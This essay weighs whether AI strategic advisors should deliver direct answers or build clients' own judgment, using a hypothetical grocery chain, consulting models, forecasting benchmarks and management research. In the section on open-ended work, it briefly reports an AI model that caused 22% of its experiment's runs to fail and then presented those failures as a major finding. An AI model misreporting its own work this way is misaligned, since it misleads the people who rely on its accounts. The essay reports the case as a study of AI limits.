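# Should AI strategic advisors deliver answers or build their clients' own judgment?

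## What strategic advice is, and two ways to give it

Strategic advice is help with the few large decisions that set an organization's course, such as whether to enter a market or commit public money to a policy. Organizations have long bought this help from management consultants. Many now also ask AI systems, such as general chatbots like ChatGPT or tools that vendors build for the job. An *AI advisor* is any AI system that an organization consults on strategic decisions. The *client* is the person or organization that asks for the advice and is responsible for the decision.

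An advisor can give the client a *direct answer* about what to do or what will happen, which the client can act on immediately. It can also give *judgment-building advice*, meant to make the client better at framing and making later decisions unaided. The choice between them can affect *organizational foresight*, an organization's ability to notice change early, imagine how it may unfold and act on it in time. A company with an excellent advisor could lose this ability without noticing for years.

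### What makes a decision strategic

A hypothetical regional grocery chain has sixty stores. Its shoppers can already order online through an outside delivery platform, which charges the chain a fee on every order. Management has to decide whether to build its own delivery service, with vans, drivers, software and possibly a warehouse.

*Handbook of Decision Making* (Nutt and Wilson, 2010) credits *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), a study of 25 such processes, with popularizing the term "strategic" for decisions like this one. These decisions are large, expensive and precedent-setting, and it is unclear even how to look for a solution.

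They are also rare. The chain will face this choice perhaps once in ten years, so nobody on the management team has had much practice at it. *Special Issue Introduction* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) describes a taxonomy by Lovallo and Sibony that separates single choices from repeated ones, and strategic decisions from those that are only called strategic. One of its categories is the "hidden" decision, a single choice that is strategic although nobody calls it that. If the chain's purchasing department signs a five-year exclusive contract with the platform as a routine renewal, the chain has settled its delivery strategy without asking anyone for strategic advice.

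Strategic decisions are hard to reverse, partly because so much else depends on them. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger identify three kinds of interdependence in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, an essay in the same journal issue. A decision can depend on others that the organization is making at the same time (the chain's store refits compete for the same money), on the decisions of other actors (the platform may cut its fee once it hears about the vans), and on decisions at other times (a warehouse bought this year limits what the chain can do in five years).

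The results of strategic advice also come slowly. If an advisor is wrong about how much milk to order, the chain finds out the next day. It may need three years to learn whether a delivery service pays, and by then fuel prices and shoppers' habits will have changed, so even a clear loss would not settle whether building the service was a mistake given what management knew. This also makes strategic decisions hard to study. Rosenzweig argues in *The four categories of decision making* that they are poorly suited to careful laboratory controls, and that less is known about how to make them well.

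Finally, part of the work is *framing*, which means deciding what the question is, which options count and what a good result would be before anyone looks for an answer. The chain's managers are asking whether to build a delivery service, but their real problem may be that younger shoppers find the stores expensive, which delivery would not fix. *Strategic Problem Formulation*, a review of five models of strategic decision-making, treats identifying and structuring problems as a critical task for senior managers. Nickerson and Argyres, whose work Leiblein and colleagues also summarize, add that a superficial formulation can destroy value before the organization has decided anything.

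### What kinds of advice there are

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines advice as any opinion or information that one person shares with another about a specific decision. The definition can be extended fairly easily to AI systems.

This definition is broad. For a long time researchers used a much narrower one, a recommendation of which option to choose. In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) added three other kinds. An advisor can recommend against an option ("whatever you do, don't sign the exclusive contract"), supply information about the options, such as what other grocers spend per delivery, or suggest how to decide, such as by scoring each option on cost and control and adding up the points. They also looked at social support, which is sympathy about how hard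 the decision is.

*How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes two studies in which people mostly preferred information to other kinds of advice. In the first, hundreds of students read fictional scenarios, such as choosing which job to apply for, and rated how satisfied they would be with various combinations of advice from a friend. They welcomed every kind, but consistently preferred information about one or more of the options. In the second, new students imagined consulting an expert about where to locate a store, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance. They again rated information highest, but rated being told which option to choose much higher than students had in the first study, especially for the investment.

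According to Jarrett, the second study changed both the scenarios and the source of the advice, so it is hard to say which change made a plain recommendation more welcome. The participants were also students imagining how they would feel, and Dalal and Bonaccio wanted more research before anyone generalized. Even if people like a kind of advice, it may not help them decide, either at the time or later.

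The same caution applies to most research on advice. Of the 143 studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 82% used laboratory experiments and 22% used field data (a few did both). In a typical experiment, a student or layperson makes a numerical estimate, sees an anonymous stranger's estimate and then revises their own, all within minutes. A management team, by contrast, may take months to make a decision and has to keep working with its advisers afterward.

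### Two replies to the grocery chain

Suppose the chain asks an AI advisor its delivery question. The platform charges $12 an order, and a van with its driver costs $36 an hour (both figures are made up).

A direct answer might be: "Do not build. Renew with the platform for two years, push for a fee below $10, and offer pickup at your twenty busiest stores. Your towns are too spread out for your own vans to be profitable."

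An advisor trying to build the managers' judgment might first ask whether delivery is meant to keep shoppers the chain is losing or to win new ones, since these call for different measures of success. It would then show that, with vans at $36 an hour and the platform at $12 an order, the chain's own vans cost less than the platform only if each makes more than three deliveries an hour, before counting software or a warehouse. The managers would write down how many deliveries they expect in their densest town and their emptiest one before seeing figures from comparable chains. They would also note what would change their minds in a year's time. This takes an afternoon instead of a minute, and the chain might still choose badly. But its managers would have a way to think about delivery costs that they could reuse when the platform changes its fee.

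A direct answer can be long and include reasons, as in a forty-page report that ends in "do not build." The two ways of advising only partly match Dalal and Bonaccio's categories. A recommendation for or against an option is plainly a direct answer, but information can be either kind of advice. The forecast "you will lose $4 million in the first year" leaves the client little to think about, whereas the client can reason with the three-deliveries rule. Advice on how to decide comes closest to building judgment, provided the client can repeat the procedure alone.

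To tell whether advice has built a client's judgment, we have to look at the client's later decisions. One way to do this is a *withdrawal test*, which takes away an aid people have been using and compares their performance with that of people who never had it.

### Schein's three models of consulting

Human consultants have argued over much the same choice for decades. The best-known treatment is by Edgar Schein, an MIT psychologist. His article *A General Philosophy of Helping*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, distinguishes three models of helping by what the helper has to assume.

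In the expert model, or "purchase of expertise" model, the client asks for information and the consultant provides it. The grocery chain might ask what its rivals pay drivers. This works if the client has correctly identified and communicated the problem, the consultant has the information, and the client has thought through the consequences of getting an answer. Schein thought these conditions are often not met.

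In the doctor-patient model, the client also hands over the diagnosis. For example, a company whose online sales are falling asks the consultant to find out why and recommend what to do. The consultant must also assume that the client has identified the right problem area, will reveal the information needed for a good diagnosis, will accept the diagnosis and follow the prescription, and will stay healthy after the consultant leaves. Schein found that grateful clients exaggerated their problems and resentful ones denied them.

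Process consultation starts from the assumption that clients often know something is wrong without knowing what. The consultant helps them work it out, mostly by asking questions, and teaches them some diagnostic skill along the way. Schein began with exploratory questions ("can you describe the situation?"), moved to diagnostic ones ("why do you think this is happening?"), and then asked what the client had tried or planned. He preferred to offer his own ideas as alternatives, phrased as questions, so that the client kept working on the problem.

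He came to this through a failure. A young high-tech company hired him to make its executive team more effective, and he sat in on weekly meetings where the managers shouted and interrupted each other. He pointed this out and they agreed, but for months nothing changed. Eventually he saw that they were fighting over which technologies would work, which nobody in the industry knew, and that they were deciding well. He became useful once he stopped correcting their manners and began writing down ideas that were getting lost.

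The story illustrates two reasons for process consultation. The client learns, and involving the client produces a better answer now because an outside consultant does not know enough about the organization to prescribe for it. An AI advisor with access to years of a company's files may know more than Schein did in his first meetings, which would weaken the second reason but not the first.

Schein advised consultants to start in process consultation mode, but not to withhold expertise when the client really needs it, for example when the client is about to make an error. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Which Model of Business Consulting is Best Suited for Your Organization?* goes further, claiming that only one of the three models leaves an organization more capable of developing itself. Schein's evidence was thirty years of his own practice, without a comparison group, so the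 claim is a credible hypothesis rather than an established finding.

### Four things that can go wrong

People who worry about direct answers may have any of four problems in mind, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill by a person or organization because a tool or another party now does the work. The chain's planners used to forecast demand for new stores, but after three years of taking forecasts from an advisor, they can no longer do it well. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model in the *Academy of Management Review* that predicts a similar loss among managers who use generative AI as a shortcut under time pressure. The model predicts the opposite effect where managers have to explain and defend their decisions.

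*Failure to learn* means never acquiring a skill because a tool did the work from the start. An analyst who joined the planning team last year has never built a forecast by hand, so there is no earlier performance against which to detect a decline. Schein's example was a child who asks a parent how to do a homework problem and is shown how.

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, because it is usually right. After finding fifty of the advisor's cost estimates sound, the chain's finance director approves the fifty-first without checking it and misses that it leaves out fuel, a mistake the director could have caught. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports a study in which participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure alone does not show how many failed to check and how many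 checked but could not tell the answer was wrong.

*Dependence* means that a client keeps using an advisor because it can no longer manage without one, whether or not the advice helps. The chain renews even when the advisor's price doubles, because nobody on the staff understands the delivery model the chain runs on. Schein remarked that consultants whose clients become too dependent have stopped consulting and become "de facto managers wearing consultant hats." Deskilling can lead to dependence, but a company that never had the skill can also become dependent.

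### How far executives rely on AI now

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers below executive level said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). The sample included only 503 executives, so the small difference between executives and managers is within the noise, but the gap between these two groups and individual contributors is much too large to be noise.

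The result seems to conflict with older research on advice. Kämmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people given more power used advice less, and a finding that professionals who considered themselves powerful were rated by others as less inclined to take coworkers' advice. Executives may discount advice from colleagues but not from AI. Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that executives in Charter's research were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. More executives than workers said they always or usually fact-check AI output (81% against 71%), yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributed this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

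Peck points out that the survey measures what executives say about their trust in AI, not whether they follow its advice on consequential decisions. Trusting a tool over oneself is also sometimes right, because the tool is sometimes better. Figures on use are more modest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two thirds used AI in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. That is little time to hand over one's judgment, although asking about an acquisition takes only minutes, and use was already rising. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a later survey of 2,700 decision-makers, commissioned by the software company SAS, in which nearly 90% said that AI agents play some part in decisions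 at their organizations.

Direct evidence of how executives behave is scarcer, though one experiment had them forecast a share price with and without AI. Individual cases mostly become public when they end in court. Engelland's *AI as executive advisor* describes one involving Krafton, a South Korean games company that owed a payout of up to $250 million to a studio it had bought. Krafton's head of corporate development warned that firing the studio's founders would not cancel the debt and would invite a lawsuit. The chief executive bypassed the company's lawyers, asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying, and carried out the multi-stage plan it gave him. A Delaware court ruled against Krafton and ordered it to reinstate the studio's head.

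## The case for delivering answers

People who want AI advisors to deliver answers see strategic advice as one more kind of expertise to buy, like legal advice or an audit. When the grocery chain plans a new warehouse, a structural engineer works out how much snow the roof must hold, and the chain's managers can acceptably approve the design without learning structural mechanics. In the supporters' view, an AI advisor should likewise answer a client's question without insisting on teaching the client strategy.

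### The argument from division of labor

The argument starts with the time that learning takes. An hour that the finance director spends learning to estimate delivery costs is an hour not spent on suppliers, staff or stores. Even a director who could become as good a forecaster as the advisor should therefore often buy the forecast. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a task should go to whoever gives up the least other work to do it. An AI advisor that can produce the forecast in a minute has very little other work displaced.

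Learning a skill is also worthwhile only if the client uses it again. If six managers each spend a four-hour afternoon working out the three-deliveries rule, they use 24 hours of senior time on a decision the chain makes about once in ten years. By the next time, some of the six will have left and the others will have forgotten much of what they learned. If they spent the same hours learning to order milk, which the chain does every day, the savings would probably exceed the cost of their time within months. The rarity of strategic decisions is therefore a reason not to train managers for them, although a client would have to calculate how rare a decision must be before training stops being worthwhile.

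Some evidence from small firms also supports delivering answers. In a field trial in Nigeria by Anderson and McKenzie, firms that got specialists to handle their marketing or finance improved more than firms whose owners took business training.

The comparison with law and engineering is imperfect, though. Someone who buys an audit relies on licensing, professional standards and the right to sue a negligent auditor, and AI advice on strategy comes with few such protections. Companies do buy advice from management consultants, who don't need a license either, but this shows only that the practice is common.

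A more serious difference is that the engineer never decides whether the chain should have a warehouse, while a strategic advisor is often asked that kind of question. Even a client who buys every answer has to choose an advisor, ask it about the right problem and notice when the reply doesn't fit the business. The division of labor reduces how much judgment the client needs, but what remains includes the hardest part.

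### The argument from respect

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Suppose the chain's chief executive asks whether to renew the platform contract. The advisor has a well-supported answer, but it replies with a series of questions because it thinks the exercise would do the executive good. It is then overriding the executive's own view of how to spend the afternoon. The executive is a competent adult who is responsible for the decision and may have other crises to handle that day. If the advisor also pretends to have no view, it is deceiving its client.

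Direct answers are a sensible default because they leave the choice with clients, who can ask for a lesson if they want one. Even Schein, who preferred to help clients work problems out for themselves, told consultants not to withhold expertise that a client really needed.

The argument that withholding answers is paternalistic applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. If an advisor's answer depends on whether a retailer wants its delivery service to keep existing shoppers or win new ones, the advisor isn't withholding anything by asking. It also isn't paternalistic to give the answer and the reasoning together.

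An organization is also made up of people with different interests. The executive who wants a quick answer may leave in two years, while the owners and staff will have to live with a management team that cannot plan. A board can require managers to write down their own estimates before they see the advisor's, much as it might require two signatures on large payments, and an advisor that follows that rule is respecting its client. I think the argument still convincingly rules out an advisor deciding on its own that the client needs to learn.

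### How good AI forecasts now are

Both arguments depend on the advisor's answers being good. For forecasts, this has become much easier to defend in the past year. The website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems predict public events. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

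Some skeptics had already changed their minds. One forecaster wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, with AI systems holding five of the top ten places in the Cup, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged that they were close. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.)

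Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. A typical one from the spring 2026 round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Each team's members forecast separately, and Metaculus combines their forecasts into one. The latest scores come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

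| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's more than 90% of the time.

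The choice of bot matters a lot. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An executive who types a question into a general chatbot is not consulting one of the winning systems, which typically search for news and combine several models' forecasts.

ForecastBench, a separate test by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results. It compares AI with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the best specialized AI's as 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score a little over 61. General models may not stay behind for long, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI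 Forecasting Agenda*, puts them about six months behind the specialized ones.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer today. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically, but warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison does not have this problem, and it also points to a near-tie.

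Matching the best human forecasters is still far from knowing the future. On ForecastBench, a perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. Harford explains that a person could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened.

But the grocery chain's managers are not superforecasters either. Tetlock's earlier research found that subject-matter specialists predicted political and economic events barely better than chance. Alexander says a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. For most clients, the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is therefore their own guess.

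### Whether people improve on the AI's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of more than 100 experiments, casts doubt on the compromise of letting the AI advise and the client adjust. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. If the advisor is the better judge, then, a client who revises its answer will tend to make it worse.

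Most of those experiments used older systems, such as classifiers that label images or predict a risk, not the generative AI that executives consult now. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

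This is good evidence for taking AI advice but weaker evidence for taking it unedited. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and their results varied widely. The comparison is also demanding because it picks the better performer after the results are in, whereas the chain's managers would have to know beforehand whether they or the advisor understood rural delivery better.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which fits the division-of-labor argument. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of the experiments may explain this pattern. They also note that their estimates do not measure how collaboration affects learning or skill retention, so it remains unclear whether a client who accepts the better answer today will be worse at making the next decision.

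### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

If answers are this good and this cheap, far more people could have them. *Design sketches* (February 2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes three tools to help make that happen.

The first would let a user ask about the future as easily as they search the web. If the grocery chain asked whether home delivery will keep growing in its region, the tool would turn this into several precise questions, such as how many online grocery orders the region's households will place next year. It would look up how similar trends have turned out, search for current information and estimate probabilities. It would then explain the result and how the questions it answered might differ from what the chain meant to ask.

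The second tool would automate scenario planning, in which people work through several possible futures. The user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors, simulates their decisions step by step and uses a "game master" model to determine what happens next. After hundreds of runs, it reports the likely outcomes and the points where small changes made a large difference. The chain could see how often the platform cuts its fee in response to new vans, then run the same scenario with fewer vans.

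The third tool would analyze public information about what other actors are doing and why. A user could select a news story about the platform and get a page on the company's likely incentives, with evidence for competing explanations.

Forethought expects these tools to empower users because good analysis is currently expensive. Large organizations and intelligence agencies can afford it, while most other people rely on intuition and pundits. Cheaper analysis would help people act in their own interests. If many people had the same analysis, it would also be harder to mislead them. This is the most attractive version of the case for answers, because a sixty-store grocer could get advice that only a national chain can buy today.

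Forethought acknowledges that governments and companies would probably get the tools first, and that those that could pay for the most computing power might use better foresight to outmaneuver everyone else. It also acknowledges that users might trust the output too much. Scenarios are especially hard to check, since nobody can tell until 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was informative.

A reader with scenario planning experience raised another problem in a reply to *AI tools for strategic awareness*, Forethought's summary of the proposals. The reader argued that the main value of scenario exercises often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. Automating the exercises could weaken decision-makers' skill at imagining futures. It could also narrow the options, because people who know the organization well would no longer contribute theirs. Harford makes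 much the same point about forecasting. Neither measures how much the process is worth, but the objection would hold even if every automated scenario were excellent.

### Why a forecasting question is not a strategic one

The forecasting results are the best evidence for direct answers, but they come from an unusual kind of question, one that tournament organizers have framed before anyone makes a forecast. "Will OpenAI file to go public before March 15, 2026?" comes with a deadline, a set of possible answers and rules for deciding which is correct. "Should we build our own delivery service?" has none of these, and the client still has to frame it.

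Strategic questions also depend on what the client does. The chain needs to compare its profits if it builds with its profits if it does not. Forecasters call these conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the top superforecasters, and they expect better measurements within months.

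Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an advisor correctly predicts that chains with their own vans will earn more than chains without them. This may be only because prosperous chains can afford vans, in which case buying vans would not make the grocer prosperous. The client needs a causal forecast, which isolates the effect of the decision.

An AI can try to produce one by holding other factors constant, such as a chain's size and its towns' density. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. Checking the result is harder, because the chain cannot both build and not build. Alexander describes a plan to test AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

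Forecasters also do worst when the past is a poor guide, as it often is in strategic decisions. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one. A company planning around AI progress would have been badly served by either group.

A defender of direct answers can break the strategic question into smaller ones that will have definite answers. An advisor could forecast how many orders an hour the chain's densest town will produce by June, or whether the platform will raise its fee this year. These forecasts would be useful, and the managers have little reason to make them themselves. But someone still has to choose which forecasts matter and weigh them against the chain's goals.

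### How AI does on open-ended work

Forecasting tournaments barely test the skill of choosing what matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, comes closer to testing it by giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

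*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. An advisor could hurt the grocery chain by making the same kind of mistake. It might find few online orders from rural towns and report weak demand, when the platform does not deliver there.

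AI models have also struggled with work based on files like a company's own. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from projects that take several weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

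These limits may not last. In Epoch AI's October round, the two leading models each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82%. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Research at Epoch AI also differs from advising a board. But a client who relies on direct answers today can expect better help with well-defined analysis than with choosing which result to base a decision on.

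### Who benefits from the answers

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Kenyan small-business owners to get either an AI mentor or a standard business guide. The mentor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave advice over WhatsApp. Over five months, it made no difference to business performance on average.

The average combined two opposite effects, with owners whose businesses were already doing well gaining about 15% from the mentor and those whose businesses were struggling doing about 8% worse. An early version of the paper suggested that the struggling owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. Later analysis attributed the difference more to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out.

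This is a problem for the division-of-labor argument, which implies that the clients least able to work out an answer themselves should benefit most. If the later explanation is right, owners needed business judgment to benefit from advice that was supposed to replace it. The percentages come from small shops in Kenya using GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so they may not apply to large companies or newer models.

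The mentor in the trial often gave owners several ideas to choose from. Another reading of the results is that a stronger advisor might have helped the struggling owners more by giving them a single recommendation that suited their business. That advisor would have needed to know what the owner could afford, what nearby competitors charged and which ideas had already failed. Much of that information was in the owner's head, and the owner would have had to recognize that it mattered.

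## The case for building the client's judgment

In the Kenyan trial, owners seem to have needed some judgment of their own before an AI mentor's advice could help them. Supporters of advice that builds judgment would expect this. They make four main arguments, each independent of the others. First, managers learn from planning, whatever happens to the plan. Second, an organization can't make good use of advice on a subject it knows nothing about. Third, practical wisdom comes from making decisions and being accountable for them. Fourth, rivals that consult the same AI models may all end up with the same strategy.

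### Planning as learning

Arie de Geus headed corporate planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In *Planning as Learning*, a 1988 article in Harvard Business Review, he argued that every management team works from a shared picture of its company, market and competitors, and that the real purpose of planning is to change that picture. Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change* quotes his best-known claim, that a company's only advantage over its competitors would eventually be how fast its managers learn. *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on his website, describes much skepticism at the time, including from some of his colleagues, about whether the word "learn" applied to decisions at the top of a company like Shell.

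His main example is a fall in the price of oil. In 1984 a barrel cost about $28, and Shell's planners wanted managers to think about what they would do at $15. The managers wanted the planners to tell them first when the price would fall, how far and for how long. Nobody knew, so the planners wrote a case study describing one way the price could collapse. They set it in April 1986, with oil at $16, and asked managers what their government would do, what their competitors would do, and what, if anything, they would do themselves.

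The actual price of oil was still $27 in early January 1986. By February 1 it was $17, and in April it was $10. De Geus wrote that having already thought through a world of cheap oil helped Shell a great deal. On this view, an accurate forecast of the collapse would have helped the managers less, because they would still have had to work out a response during it. Pierre Wack, an earlier Shell planner, had made a similar point. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* quotes him as saying that "our scenarios would be like water on a stone" unless the planners changed how decision makers saw reality.

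A little evidence comes from organizations that planned scenarios together during the uncertainty over Brexit. Research described by the World Economic Forum (2023) suggests that participants noticed things they would have missed by planning separately. They also came to believe they could jointly influence some problems that each had thought beyond its control.

De Geus was describing his own department's work, and he couldn't compare Shell with a similar oil company that had skipped the case study. Shell's later record is also mixed. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, a paper on de Geus's website, concedes that the company was still far from being a learning organization. O'Reilly's *Intent Is No Guarantee of Learning*, an extract from a book on knowledge management, points out that Shell was deliberately fostering learning at the time of a later scandal.

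The Shell example still leaves a role for AI advisors. The planners wrote the scenario, and the managers only had to answer three questions about it. An AI advisor could take a minute to write a similar scenario for the grocery chain, in which it is next June, the platform has cut its fee from $12 to $7, and the chain's new vans are half empty. The managers would lose the benefit only if the advisor answered the questions too.

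### Why advice needs a knowledgeable client

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, because people learn new things by connecting them to old ones. For example, a manager who has never run delivery routes may learn the phrase "drop density" (how close together the deliveries are) from a report without seeing what it means for a particular town, as a manager with that experience could.

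On this theory, a company that runs its own laboratory makes discoveries and also keeps people on staff who can understand other companies' discoveries. Cohen and Levinthal compared American manufacturers' research spending with survey responses from research managers, and found patterns consistent with companies investing in research partly to learn from others.

"Absorptive Capacity" (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a company probably can't quickly buy from consultants the ability to recognize and use new knowledge, since much of that ability is knowledge of the company's own needs, routines and people. The paper also describes how a company can lock itself out of a field. If it stops investing early, it later fails to see why new developments matter, so it has no reason to start again. A grocery chain that dissolved its planning team might never notice the developments it was missing.

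Recent research suggests that a knowledgeable client could improve an AI's advice by spotting false analogies. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, summarizes a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared people with eight language models at matching business problems to analogous cases. The models rarely missed a valid analogy but often suggested spurious ones that seemed coherent, whereas people often missed valid analogies but rarely misapplied them. For example, an AI advisor might tell the grocery chain to run its own delivery vans because a furniture retailer profits from doing so. Someone at the chain would then have to notice that the analogy fails because customers will wait two weeks for furniture but not for groceries.

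An AI advisor will explain its advice again in simpler words as often as the client likes, so clients may need less background to understand advice than they did when Cohen and Levinthal were writing in 1990. They still need to judge whether the advice fits their business, which is harder than understanding it.

The argument also supports a cheaper option than training the whole management team. Cohen and Levinthal discussed "gatekeepers," the few employees who follow outside developments and translate them for everyone else. Two or three people who understand delivery might be enough for the chain to use an advisor's answers well, although Cohen and Levinthal warned that the gatekeepers' colleagues need enough background to understand what they are told.

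### Practical wisdom and accountability

Some knowledge is hard to write down. Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian, Mehreen Ashraf and Patrick Haack study what they call managerial phronesis, after the Greek word for practical wisdom. As Nordqvist describes it, managers with this wisdom can tell which facts matter in a particular situation and draw on what they learned from earlier ones. Such a manager might sense that a supplier's complaint about late payment is really about a broken promise.

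In their model, which the *Academy of Management Review* published online in August 2026, managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure could lose some of this wisdom. Because the AI supplies the first interpretation of a problem, they have less reason to gather information firsthand, ask colleagues who see things differently or examine why a proposal seems sensible, and each time they lose a chance to learn. The researchers call the gradual result "epistemic de-skilling," a loss of the ability to form knowledge for oneself.

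Accountability can produce the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling." Managers who know they will have to justify a decision have a reason to question the AI's answer and test their own reasoning against it. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) reports that the researchers think even AI systems' often poor explanations help, because managers then have to fill the gaps themselves. Learning this way takes persistent effort. If the researchers are right, AI systems that explain their answers better could teach managers less.

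The model is theoretical, and the researchers did not measure managers' wisdom before and after they used AI. Chief executives also often face time pressure and accountability at once, as when they must make a decision by Wednesday and defend it to the board on Friday. Only measurement could show which has more influence on how they use AI.

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Csaszar and colleagues had 348 people evaluate startups, with or without a time limit and with or without a language model. They report that people short of time took a narrower view of the problem, while those using a language model took a broader but shallower one. Neither the time limit nor the language model improved people's strategic foresight, meaning their ability to predict strategic outcomes. A single task cannot reveal a gradual loss of skill, which would take a withdrawal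 test to measure.

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that executives' judgment is worth protecting. Csaszar and colleagues summarize a study by Kumar and colleagues in which machine learning models trained on past acquisitions could outperform human decision makers at prediction. The study judged deals by how the stock market reacted to them. Keeping executives in practice at this kind of prediction may mainly preserve their mistakes.

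People also learn little from experience when results are slow and unclear. Managers can become wise about suppliers and staff by dealing with them every week, but a decision as rare as the one about delivery gives them little practice and no clear result to learn from. This is a serious weakness in the practical-wisdom argument, because managers have the least chance to develop wisdom about the decisions that most need it.

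Supporters can answer that building judgment is different from preserving it. Shell's planners tried to change how managers saw the oil market because they thought the managers were ignoring a real danger. If the grocery chain's managers write down how many deliveries they expect before seeing figures from comparable chains, they will find out how wrong they were. A manager who only receives the right answer may keep a mistaken belief about rural demand.

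The skeptic's point also applies more to forecasting than to framing. Csaszar and colleagues rank strategic tasks by the causal reasoning they require. The simplest is projecting a trend, which AI already does well. Harder tasks are estimating the effect of a familiar action and predicting the effect of an untried one. The hardest is inventing a new way for a business to work, as Sam Walton did with Walmart's network of stores and warehouses. At every level, Csaszar and colleagues assign framing the problem to people, at least for now.

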